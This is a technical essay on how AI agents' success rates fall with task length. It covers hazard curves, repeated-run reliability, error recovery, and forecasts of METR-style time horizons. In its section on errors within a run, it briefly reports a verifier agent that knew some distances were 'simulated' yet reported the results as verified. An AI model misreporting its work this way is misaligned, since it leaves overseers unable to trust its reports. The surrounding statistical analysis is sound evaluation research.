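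Such a sharp drop looks more like a rising hazard than a falling one, but METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours. If seven of them were longer than 2 hours, and the agent either always or never solved each one, then even if a curve correctly predicted 15% success on tasks of that length, the agent would fail all seven about a third of the time.

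## Finding out why the failure rate changes with length

The falling hazard that Hamilton found in METR's data could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, or only that easy tasks make up a growing share of those they still complete at greater lengths. Zhao showed that a single success curve can't distinguish between these explanations, no matter how many runs it includes.

Whether to split a long job into fresh sessions depends partly on why the hazard falls. If agents become less likely to fail as they work, splitting the job would lose that gain. If the hazard falls only because tasks differ in difficulty, there is no such gain to lose, and finding out which tasks are hard is more useful.

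### Failure without chance

Even a constant hazard doesn't have to mean that agents fail at random during a run. Suppose that the jobs in some field consist of subtasks drawn from a large pool, and that an agent can always do 98% of the subtasks and can never do the other 2%. It completes a job with n subtasks only if it can do all of them, so its success rate is 0.98^n. This is an exponential curve with a half-life of 34 subtasks, yet if the agent fails a job once, it will fail that job every time, at the same subtask.

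On this account, human time is a rough measure of how many different things a job requires, and the hazard is the share of those things that the agent hasn't learned to do. Running the agent several times and taking a vote wouldn't help, but training it on the missing 2% would.

The hazard in the example falls if long jobs repeat the same kinds of work, as they often do. If a 200-step job involves only 50 kinds of subtask, the agent completes it with probability 0.98^50, or 36%, rather than 0.98^200, or 2%. Long jobs may also offer more ways around an obstacle, which would lower the hazard too. Both effects can occur without the agent becoming more careful as it goes on.

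### Running the same task again

Running each task several times shows how much an agent's failures depend on which task it is given. All-k success, which papers often write as pass^k, is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. If the agent has the same chance p of success on every task, its all-k success is p^k. If p varies between tasks, the average of p^k is higher than the k-th power of the average p. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves this and recommends the gap as a quick check for hidden differences between tasks. With two runs, the gap equals the variance of p between tasks.

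Benchmarks that repeat their tasks find large gaps between success on one attempt and success on every attempt. Khanal and colleagues cite results from τ-bench, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but on only 25% in all eight attempts. The drop is a sign of unreliability, as they say, but if all the tasks had been equally hard, the model would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2% of them. The much higher figure of 25% suggests that some tasks were harder than others.

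*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 58% and an estimated 47% chance of passing all 20 runs of a task. If the tasks had been equally hard, that chance would have been 0.002%. The 47% estimate is based on raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which somewhat overstates the chance. For GPT-5.2, the same method gives 11.8%, but the model passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. Even 8.7% is far higher than would be expected if the tasks were equally hard.

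The bias is larger with fewer runs. If an agent passes four of eight runs, squaring its success rate gives 25%, but both runs succeed in only 21% of the pairs of different runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates the chance of at least one success in k runs by averaging over all subsets of k runs, and the same method works for the chance that all k succeed. It also notes that a task with no observed successes may still have a success probability above zero. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail eight times in a row 17% of the time.

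A gap proves that tasks differ, but not that their differences explain the falling hazard. To test that, we can compare repeated runs with longer tasks. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate λ. The chance that k runs of length t all succeed is e^(−kλt), which is also the chance that one run of length kt succeeds. If the mix of failure rates is the same at both lengths, averaging over tasks gives

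all-k success at length t = S(kt).

If differences between tasks fully explain why the failure rate changes with length, an agent should complete two-hour tasks as often as it completes one-hour tasks twice in a row. All-k success will be higher than S(kt) if the hazard rises within each task, because k short runs never reach the riskier later part, and lower if the hazard falls.

The next table applies this to four agents with the same success curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is task length in human hours. All four complete half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

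| Within each task | Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed | Eight runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls, all tasks alike | 25% | 0.4% |
| Hazard constant, tasks differ | 33% | 11% |
| Hazard rises in proportion to length, tasks differ | 41% | 26% |
| Outcome fixed in advance | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours are closest to the third row. It always succeeded on a third of them, never on another third and sometimes on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was about one half, two runs of the same task both succeeded about 42% of the time. The 90-minute to 3-hour range is centred near GPT-5's T50, and at twice that length METR's logistic curve gives a success rate of 33% to 36% for the usual values of β. The 42% is higher, which suggests that the hazard on a given task rises, as it would if some tasks contained an obstacle that GPT-5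 could never get past. But METR had so few tasks of this length that the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Making one kind of task longer

The test above assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of failure rates, which is doubtful when they involve different kinds of work. In the benchmark of Khanal and colleagues, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer ones. If the hazard were constant, 76.3% success at 5 minutes would mean 20% at 30 minutes and 0.2% at 2 hours. The pooled hazard per human minute therefore falls steeply as tasks get longer.

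The agents probably weren't becoming less likely to fail as they worked. The last success rate is 1.6 percentage points higher than the one before, and a survival function can't rise. With 99 tasks in each group, that difference could be noise, but the longer tasks also involve different work, not just more of it. For example, the shortest document-processing tasks convert a spreadsheet file to another format, while the longest combine five interlinked technical specifications into one document.

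For the strongest models, success rates also varied more between tasks at greater lengths. The variance was at least 2.37 times as large among tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours as among the shortest tasks. A mixture of hazards would have this effect, since models usually succeed even at a hard task if it is short enough. But each success rate came from only a few runs, so part of the variance is due to chance.

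A better test makes the same kind of task longer. Liu, Su and colleagues (*SkillHorizon*, 2026) generated tasks in seven simulated business environments by linking more and more activities together. They measured a task's length by counting the tokens (pieces of text) in the tool calls and results of a reference solution, so the length doesn't depend on how the tested agent behaves. Their 1,050 tasks fall into five length groups, with upper limits that double from 64K to 1M tokens.

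With a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate. The table compares this prediction with the results for two of the doublings.

| Model | 256K, predicted from 128K | 256K, actual | 1M, predicted from 512K | 1M, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 66.3% | 74.8% | 36.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.7% | 45.2% | 15.6% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.9% | 43.8% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
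| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34.3% | 44.3% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4% | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Success exceeds the prediction in every row, and also in the doubling from 256K to 512K. The pooled hazard falls for all five models.

But success rates differ widely between environments. In the 1M group, Grok 4.6 passed at least 58 of its 60 tasks in the two environments for social-media campaigns and document work, and none of its 60 tasks in the two for research and manufacturing. Its overall success rate of 52.4% averages over these differences. The hazard can also rise within a single environment. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 97% of field-maintenance tasks in the shortest group. With a constant hazard, it would still pass about 58% of tasks 16 times as long, but it passed none of the 30 tasks in the longest group. The 97% is uncertain because it comes from so few tasks, and a constant hazard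 would be just about plausible if the true rate were nearer 83%.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents often give up on large tasks. They looked at failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, and measured the share that had met less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of the tool calls left. This share rose from 2.4% in the shortest group of tasks to 54.0% in the longest. An agent that stops early because a task looks too big may be behaving differently from the beginning, rather than failing at a late, dangerous step. If so, we can learn little about short tasks from the first part of a long one.

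### A test with chains of identical steps

Lengthening an artificial task comes closer to adding more of the same work. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used four families of these tasks. In three of them, the model tracked account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or applied a series of edits to a text. In the fourth, the agent followed a hidden chain of links, using a tool at each hop to find the next link. Mittal collected 10,664 runs from nine models, most of them small or dated by 2026 standards.

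For each combination of model and task family, Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success: geometric (a constant hazard per step), a sudden threshold and a straight line. The geometric curve fit best in 28 of 36 cases. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. This is some evidence that the hazard is roughly constant within one kind of task, but it is limited because the alternatives didn't include a Weibull curve or any other curve with a gently rising or falling hazard.

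The results on the chain of links suggest a rising hazard for the stronger models:

| Model | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | 16 hops if the hazard were constant from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

All of the published rates are multiples of 1/15 to within rounding, so each cell probably had 15 runs, which is few enough for chance to affect the rates considerably. The weakest results are hard to interpret at all. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to improve from 7% at 4 hops to 33% at 16.

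Mittal then used the average reliability per step, 0.61, to project success on longer tasks, and reported 0.42 for 8 steps. A single reliability of 0.61 would give 0.61^8, which is only 0.019. Mittal doesn't explain the calculation, but raising the reliability for each model and task family to the eighth power before averaging would account for the higher figure, because cases with a reliability close to 1 keep the average high.

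We can check this by assuming that reliability follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.305 and 0.195, it has a mean of 0.61 and puts most of its weight near 0 and 1.

| Steps | One reliability of 0.61 | Average over the beta distribution | Mittal's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
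| 30 | practically 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The match doesn't prove that Mittal did this, but it would explain the projections. They also show how pooling produces a falling hazard. Every case in the average has a constant hazard, yet the projected hazard falls from 2.2% per step between 8 and 15 steps to 0.3% between 30 and 100. An analyst who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that each agent becomes about seven times less likely to fail at each step as a task goes on.

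The same thing appears in Mittal's measured results. On METR's logistic curve, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by β ln 2. Mittal found a drop of 0.44 per doubling for all the models together over the three families without a tool, so β is about 0.63. The pooled hazard therefore falls, although a constant hazard was the best of the three shapes in most individual cases.

Mittal also tested whether the growing record of the conversation explains the decline. Shortening this record while keeping the number of steps the same made success fall faster, by 0.69 per doubling. Giving the model all the steps in a single prompt barely changed the rate of decline (0.40 per doubling). Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters rather than the length of the text. But the shortened record may have left out information the model needed, so this experiment can't rule out a separate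 effect of text length.

### Joining two tasks

Whether agents become safer as they proceed can be tested more directly by joining tasks together. Take two tasks, A and B, and measure how often the agent completes each one on its own. Then give it both in one run, with B starting from the finished work of A. If completing A has no effect on the agent's prospects in B, then

S(a + b) = S(a)S(b),

where a and b are the lengths of the two tasks.

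Suppose an agent completes 80% of the A tasks and 70% of the B tasks. If doing A has no effect on B, it should complete about 56% of the joined tasks, the product of the two rates. If it completes 48%, its success rate on B after completing A is 60% instead of 70%, which suggests that errors from A carry over or that the longer history makes B harder. If it completes 64%, working on A has helped it with B. With about 300 joined tasks, a difference of 8 points is nearly three standard errors, ignoring the uncertainty in the two separate rates.

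If we pair tasks at random, differences between them can't produce this result, because the average of the products is then the product of the averages. This is the main advantage over comparing short benchmark tasks with long ones. If we paired hard tasks with hard ones and easy with easy, the average success rate on the joined tasks would be higher than the product of the separate averages, even if the agent started B afresh. The same would happen if both halves needed a skill that the agent lacked.

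It helps to run some pairs in the opposite order and some with an unrelated task in place of A. If the unrelated task lowers success on B as much as A does, the problem is probably the length of the run rather than mistakes in the earlier work.

### Errors within a run

Researchers can also look for a changing hazard in logs of individual steps, but it is easy to measure the wrong thing. In Mittal's long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard.

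That accuracy includes steps taken after a run's first error, and Mittal's agents rarely recovered from one. The hazard of a first error concerns only runs that haven't made one yet. Suppose a 30-step run has a 3% chance of its first error at each step, and every step after the first error is wrong. Average accuracy is 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over the last ten, although the hazard never changes. Mittal also reports that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through. A constant hazard would give that average position if 88% of the runs made an error. To measure the hazard at each step, we would have to find what share of the runs with no earlier error made one at that step.

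Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, every step was labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

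Differences between runs can produce the same figures that Rahman and colleagues take as evidence that one error leads to the next. Suppose that 12% of software-engineering runs have a 40.4% chance of an error at every step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, and the other 88% never make one. A wrong step can only occur in an error-prone run, so the next step is wrong 40.4% of the time. After a correct step, which usually comes from a run that never errs, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time.

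Looking at errors several steps apart would help distinguish the two explanations. If each step depends only on the one before, the effect of an error fades quickly and the chance of another error five steps later is 5.5%, whereas if some runs are more error-prone than others, that chance is still 40.4%. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task would also help. The Toolathlon results described earlier come from such a comparison, and one unusual tool call still made another more likely, so at least part of the effect probably occurs within runs.

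Programs that watch an agent and predict whether it will fail face the same problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) argues that testing them on many tasks at once may confuse task difficulty with signs that a particular run is going wrong. A program could score well just by recognising hard tasks. The study therefore looks at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, where the difficulty is constant.

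### How quickly errors clear

The hazard on a single task settles to a constant if runs move between clean and contaminated states much faster than they fail. Whether this happens depends on how long errors last.

Based on the figures of Rahman and colleagues, a run of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. If we defined the agent's state by whether its last step was correct, the settling time constant would be less than two steps in both fields, and we would expect the hazard to be constant almost from the start.

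This would be a mistake, because a step can be correct while the work still contains earlier errors. Among failed runs in the two fields, 84.1% ended with a correct step. After a first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of cases. A bug can stay in a program while the agent takes dozens of sensible steps elsewhere, so contamination can last much longer than a run of wrong steps.

Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. A hazard that levels off quickly is therefore more plausible for programming with good tests than for computer use.

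In the failed runs annotated by Wang and colleagues, the median gap between the error and its symptom was 67% of the run, which seems to point towards slow clearing. But this figure comes from 88 question-answering runs, many of them short, and the median gap was only 5.5 steps. Whether that is a long gap depends on how long runs would otherwise last. In the three-state chain with q = 0.03, r = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the average gap between a fatal error and the failure is 4 steps, and the hazard settles quickly relative to the average run of 187 steps.

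In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

Failed runs alone can't give a general recovery rate, but these agents seem to have repaired some of their errors. In 11 runs, the annotator, a language model called Claude, placed the origin of the failure later than human labellers had placed the decisive mistake. Wang and colleagues checked these runs and found that most of the earlier mistakes were real but that the agents had repaired them. Claude's annotations were within one step of the human labels in 59% of the 88 runs, but no one has yet compared them with a full set of human annotations.

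SkillHorizon gives a recovery rate that covers successful runs as well as failed ones. When a piece of work failed a check, Liu and colleagues recorded whether it passed a later one. Agents recovered within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the shortest group of tasks and 73.0% on the longest. The rate fell for all five models, by between 8.4 percentage points for Grok 4.6 and 22.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every unrecovered error ended the run, an agent would recover from an average of about seven errors before the fatal one on the shortest tasks, and from fewer than three on the longest. A chain fitted to short tasks would therefore overestimate success on long ones.

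This comparison is between short and long tasks, so it doesn't show that recovery gets worse during a run. The longer tasks have more connections between activities, which could make their errors harder to fix from the start. But the agent did do worse when it needed results from earlier in the run that a summary had since replaced in its working context. Its work then passed the first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the results were still there. After further attempts, the pass rates were 89.8% and 91.8%, so losing the earlier text mostly slowed recovery rather than preventing it.

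The recovery rates also suggest that one contaminated state isn't enough. On the shortest tasks, agents recovered 84.4% of the time within three checks. If every check had the same chance of success, agents would have recovered in about 92% of the remaining cases within four more checks, but they did so in only about 22%. On the longest tasks, the expected figure is 80% and the actual figure is 11%. Some of the agents may have stopped trying. If that doesn't explain the gap, there seem to be at least two kinds of error, one that agents fix almost immediately and another that they hardly ever fix. A chain would need a separate state for each, and the errors that are hard to fix would determine how long the hazard takes to settle.

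### Testing the Markov property

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks each fitted chain in the two ways described earlier. The first check is whether also knowing the previous state would improve the chain's predictions enough to justify the extra parameters, and the second is whether the chain reproduces the times to success in the logs. Together, the checks accepted all 30 sets of logs generated from a simple chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The second check is weak on its own, however. When the researchers generated 15 sets of logs from a process that depended on the last two states, the second check didn't reject the simple chain for any of them, while the first rejected it for all 15. A fitted chain can therefore reproduce how long runs take and still be wrong about the steps they go through, which would matter when using it to decide between preventing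 errors and repairing them.

The full procedure also has to group the logged steps into states before it can fit a chain. To test the full procedure, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven simulated agent frameworks. They fitted a chain to half of the runs and used it to predict the curve of success against step budget for the other half. The predictions were never off by more than 0.053, or about 5 percentage points, and the median of the seven curves' largest errors was 0.048.

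These results are good, but all seven sets of logs came from true Markov chains, with some noise added to the description of each step. They show that the procedure can recover a Markov chain when one generated the logs, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains.

Even a clear rejection on real logs would be ambiguous, because pooling tasks of different difficulty can make errors appear to depend on earlier steps when they don't. In the earlier example, where 12% of runs are error-prone, no step affects any other. Yet the chance of an error is 1.9% after two correct steps and 40.4% after a wrong step followed by a correct one, because the earlier mistake suggests that the run is error-prone. The test would reject a chain based on the last step alone, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that a mistake still affects the agent two steps later. Applying the test to many runs of the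 same task would remove the differences in difficulty, and any remaining dependence on earlier steps would be better evidence that the states leave out something about the run itself.

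## Predicting success at lengths and reliabilities not yet measured

We can make some predictions from a fitted curve without knowing why an agent's failure rate changes with task length. Within the range of lengths in a benchmark, the choice of curve makes a moderate difference. METR found that reasonable curves for Claude Opus 4.6 gave T50s that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and T80s by a factor of 2, while the estimates for most other models varied less. Outside that range, predictions depend mostly on the structure we assume.

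### Five extrapolations from one horizon

Suppose an agent has a T50 of 300 human minutes. The table extends its success curve using five structures that all pass through that point:

- a constant hazard;
- a Weibull curve with shape k = 0.6, a typical value in Hamilton's analysis;
- a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83;
- two equal phases in series, so that the second error ends the run;
- a plateau, with no risk on a third of tasks and the same constant hazard on all the others.

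We chose β = 0.83 so that the log-logistic curve is as steep as the Weibull at T50. When we plot success against the logarithm of length, the Weibull's slope there is −k(ln 2)/2 and the log-logistic's is −β/4, so the two match when β = 2k ln 2.

| Structure | T80 | T90 | T99 | Success at 20 hours | Success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 97 min | 46 min | 4.3 min | 6% | 0.4% |
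| Weibull | 45 min | 13 min | 16 s | 20% | 9% |
| Log-logistic | 57 min | 21 min | 1.2 min | 24% | 15% |
| Two phases in series | 147 min | 95 min | 27 min | 0.9% | practically 0 |
| Plateau | 77 min | 35 min | 3.3 min | 34% | 33% |

The T80s differ by a factor of about 3 and the T99s by a factor of about 100. A good measurement of T80 would rule out some of the rows. A T80 of 50 minutes, for example, would make two phases in series very unlikely. But the measurement would not easily distinguish the Weibull from the log-logistic, because their T80s are only 12 minutes apart, and their T99s still differ by a factor of 4.6.

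### The 99% horizon

Ord reports a larger gap in Hamilton's fits to METR's data, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The table's gap is smaller because we gave the two curves the same T50 and the same slope at that point. The log-logistic's T99 is then e^(0.92/k) times the Weibull's. This ratio is 4.6 when k = 0.6 and reaches 20 only when k is about 0.31, which is lower than Hamilton's estimate even for people.

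Curves fitted separately don't have to match at T50. If the log-logistic had the same T50 but a β of 1.13, its T99 would be 20 times that of a Weibull with k = 0.6. Its T80 would also be 88 minutes instead of 57, so some of the disagreement would lie well inside the range of the data. A twentyfold gap therefore depends on the fitted parameters as well as the two formulas.

Both formulas also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. METR's alternative caps success at 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. Adding this ceiling to the log-logistic in the table cuts T99 from 72 seconds to 32 and leaves the agent with no 99.9% horizon. With a ceiling of 98.9%, it wouldn't have a 99% horizon either.

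This is one reason why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. The results would also be more sensitive to broken tasks. If a bug makes 1% of the tasks in a benchmark impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to separate the two curves by their failure rates on very easy work. He gives the failure rate as 0.01% under both curves, which must be a slip, because no amount of data could separate equal rates. If one of them should be 0.1%, we can recover his figure from the usual formula for comparing two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

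n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0001, n is about 10,600, or about 21,000 for both groups.

Testing one agent against two predicted failure rates takes fewer tasks, but still thousands, because failures are so rare. In 4,700 tasks, we would expect 4.7 failures at a rate of 0.1% and about half a failure at 0.01%. We could reject the higher rate if the agent failed at most once, which would happen about 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.1% and 92% of the time if it were 0.01%. Repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't be enough.

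The curves would be easier to compare at a length where failures are less rare. On one-minute tasks, the Weibull in the table gives a failure rate of 2.2% and the log-logistic gives 0.9%. If we already knew T50 and the slope, roughly 600 independent one-minute tasks would be enough to tell the two curves apart. That is feasible, but it is more than twice the total number of tasks, of all lengths, in METR's current suite.

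### Tasks longer than a working day

Long tasks have the opposite problem, because failures are common but tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks in its suite that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. None takes more than 30 hours. According to a progress report by METR (2026), even the expanded suite was nearly saturated by February.

When an agent passes most of the longest tasks in a suite, it is hard to estimate its T50, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a T50 of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

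We can still answer some questions with 31 long tasks. In the first table, predicted success at 20 hours is 6% with a constant hazard and 20% with the Weibull, and about 33 independent 20-hour tasks would usually be enough to tell them apart. Separating the Weibull's 20% from the log-logistic's 24% would take about 1,000 tasks. One human attempt at each of those would take 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

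The lengths of the longest tasks are also less certain. Cotra notes that researchers more often have to guess them. METR points out that the longest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. When METR capped every task at 8 hours, recent models' T50s fell by 10–15%. This is a modest drop, but the cap can't correct errors below 8 hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

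METR has since released a newer suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used for their November evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

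The 16-hour limit applies to the older suite, and the range of measured lengths has since grown. But the human times for the added tasks are estimates. Errors as large as those in METR's earlier estimates could change both the curve's T50 and its apparent shape.

Results from real work also suggest that success falls gradually with task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. A constant hazard matched to the first figure would give about 21% for the second group. A Weibull curve through both points has a k of about 0.44. This isn't a direct check on METR's curve, because OpenAI estimates task lengths and judges success differently, and researchers may give agents only the long tasks that seem suitable.

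### Forecasting T99 from the trend in T50

T99 is very hard to measure, so one might forecast it from the trend in T50. METR expects horizons at higher reliabilities to follow a similar trend, since T50 and T80 have grown at similar rates. The Forethought essay cites Kwa and colleagues' estimates that T50 doubles every 212 days and T80 every 213 days.

In the same essay, Ord argues that this suggests a uniform fall in the hazard. He claims that dividing the hazard by c at every length multiplies every horizon by c, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true for a constant hazard but not in general. Dividing the hazard by c also divides the cumulative hazard H(t) by c, so every horizon grows by a factor of c only if H(ct) = cH(t) for all t. Setting t = 1 gives H(c) = cH(1). If this holds for every c, the cumulative hazard is a straight line and the hazard is constant.

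For other curves, we can find the new horizons by noting that dividing the hazard by c turns S(t) into S(t)^(1/c). The table shows the effect of halving the five agents' hazards.

| Structure | T50 multiplied by | T99 multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 | 2 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Two phases in series | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Plateau | no limit | 2.0 |

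All of a Weibull's horizons grow by the same factor, c^(1/k) rather than c. For the log-logistic and the series, T50 grows faster than T99. The plateau rises from 33% to 58%, so the agent no longer has a T50 because its success never falls to one half.

To multiply every horizon by c, the whole curve must stretch from S(t) to S(t/c). The hazard then becomes h(t/c)/c, so each stage of the old hazard also lasts c times as long. In a continuous-time Markov chain, dividing every transition rate by c has this effect. This would be an odd way for an agent to improve, because it would make errors less often but also take longer to correct them.

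More realistic improvements change the shape of the success curve. In the clean–contaminated–failed chain with q = 0.03, r = 0.20 and b = 0.05, halving the error probability q raises T50 from 130 steps to 246, a factor of 1.9, but raises T99 only from about 4.7 steps to 6.9, a factor of 1.5. On very short tasks, a run fails only if it picks up an error and then fails before correcting it. Halving q halves the chance of this, but that chance grows roughly with the square of the length, so T99 rises by much less than a factor of 2.

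A small change in the shape parameter k can make T50 and T99 move in opposite directions. If the Weibull agent's T50 doubled to 600 minutes while its k fell from 0.6 to 0.5, its T99 would drop from 16 seconds to 8.

The similar trends in T50 and T80 are some evidence for a stretch, but only over the part of the curve between 50% and 80%. If the slopes show no trend, a T99 calculated from the same fitted curves as T50 and T80 will double at the same rate, even if agents aren't getting any better at very short tasks. Individual agents can also depart from the trend. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the published T50 grew by a factor of 4.9 and T80 by only 1.8, although METR's slope penalty and errors in task length may account for some of the difference.

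OpenAI's results allow a rough check on longer work. Agents completed 23% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks and 13% of the 4-to-8-hour tasks in March 2026, and 46% and 35% in October. The cumulative hazard fell by a factor of 1.9 in both groups, which is consistent with the hazard falling by that factor at every length. On a Weibull curve with a k of about 0.45, such a fall would make the horizon at every success rate about four times as long. But there are only two groups, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

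Even if stretching continues, the time by which T99 lags behind T50 depends on the structure. This lag equals the doubling time multiplied by log₂(T50/T99). Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, T99 would reach any given length 24 months after T50 if the hazard were constant, 41 months after with the Weibull, 32 with the log-logistic and 14 with two phases in series. A forecast of when an agent will do five-hour tasks with 99% reliability could therefore be off by more than two years even if the trend in T50 held exactly.

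### Reporting a prediction

Anyone predicting an agent's success at a given task length should state whose completion time defines that length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Multiplying every task length by the same number multiplies every agent's horizon by that number, so the horizons' growth rate stays the same.

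The report should also describe the tasks and define success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes on real work at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Those figures are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons he gets by extrapolating METR's benchmark with a general index of AI capabilities. Some of the gap may arise because specialists can be much faster than the people METR times, but choosing between the Weibull and the log-logistic could not close it. According to Newsroom America, one of METR's new tasks had models design evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A curve fitted to automatically graded coding tasks isn't a forecast of success on work like that.

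Finally, the report should give the range of lengths tested, list the structures compared, and show how much any prediction outside that range varies between them. Structures that predict held-out tasks badly can be left out, but a structure shouldn't be dropped just because another fits slightly better. For the agent in the first table, a report might read:

*T50 is 300 minutes, timed on skilled people new to the project, where success means passing hidden automatic tests. We tested the agent on tasks of 1 minute to 8 hours. The Weibull, log-logistic and plateau models predicted held-out task families about equally well, while the constant hazard and the two-phase series did worse. Across the first three, predicted success at 20 hours is 20–34%, and T99 is between 16 seconds and 3.3 minutes. These ranges don't include sampling error.*
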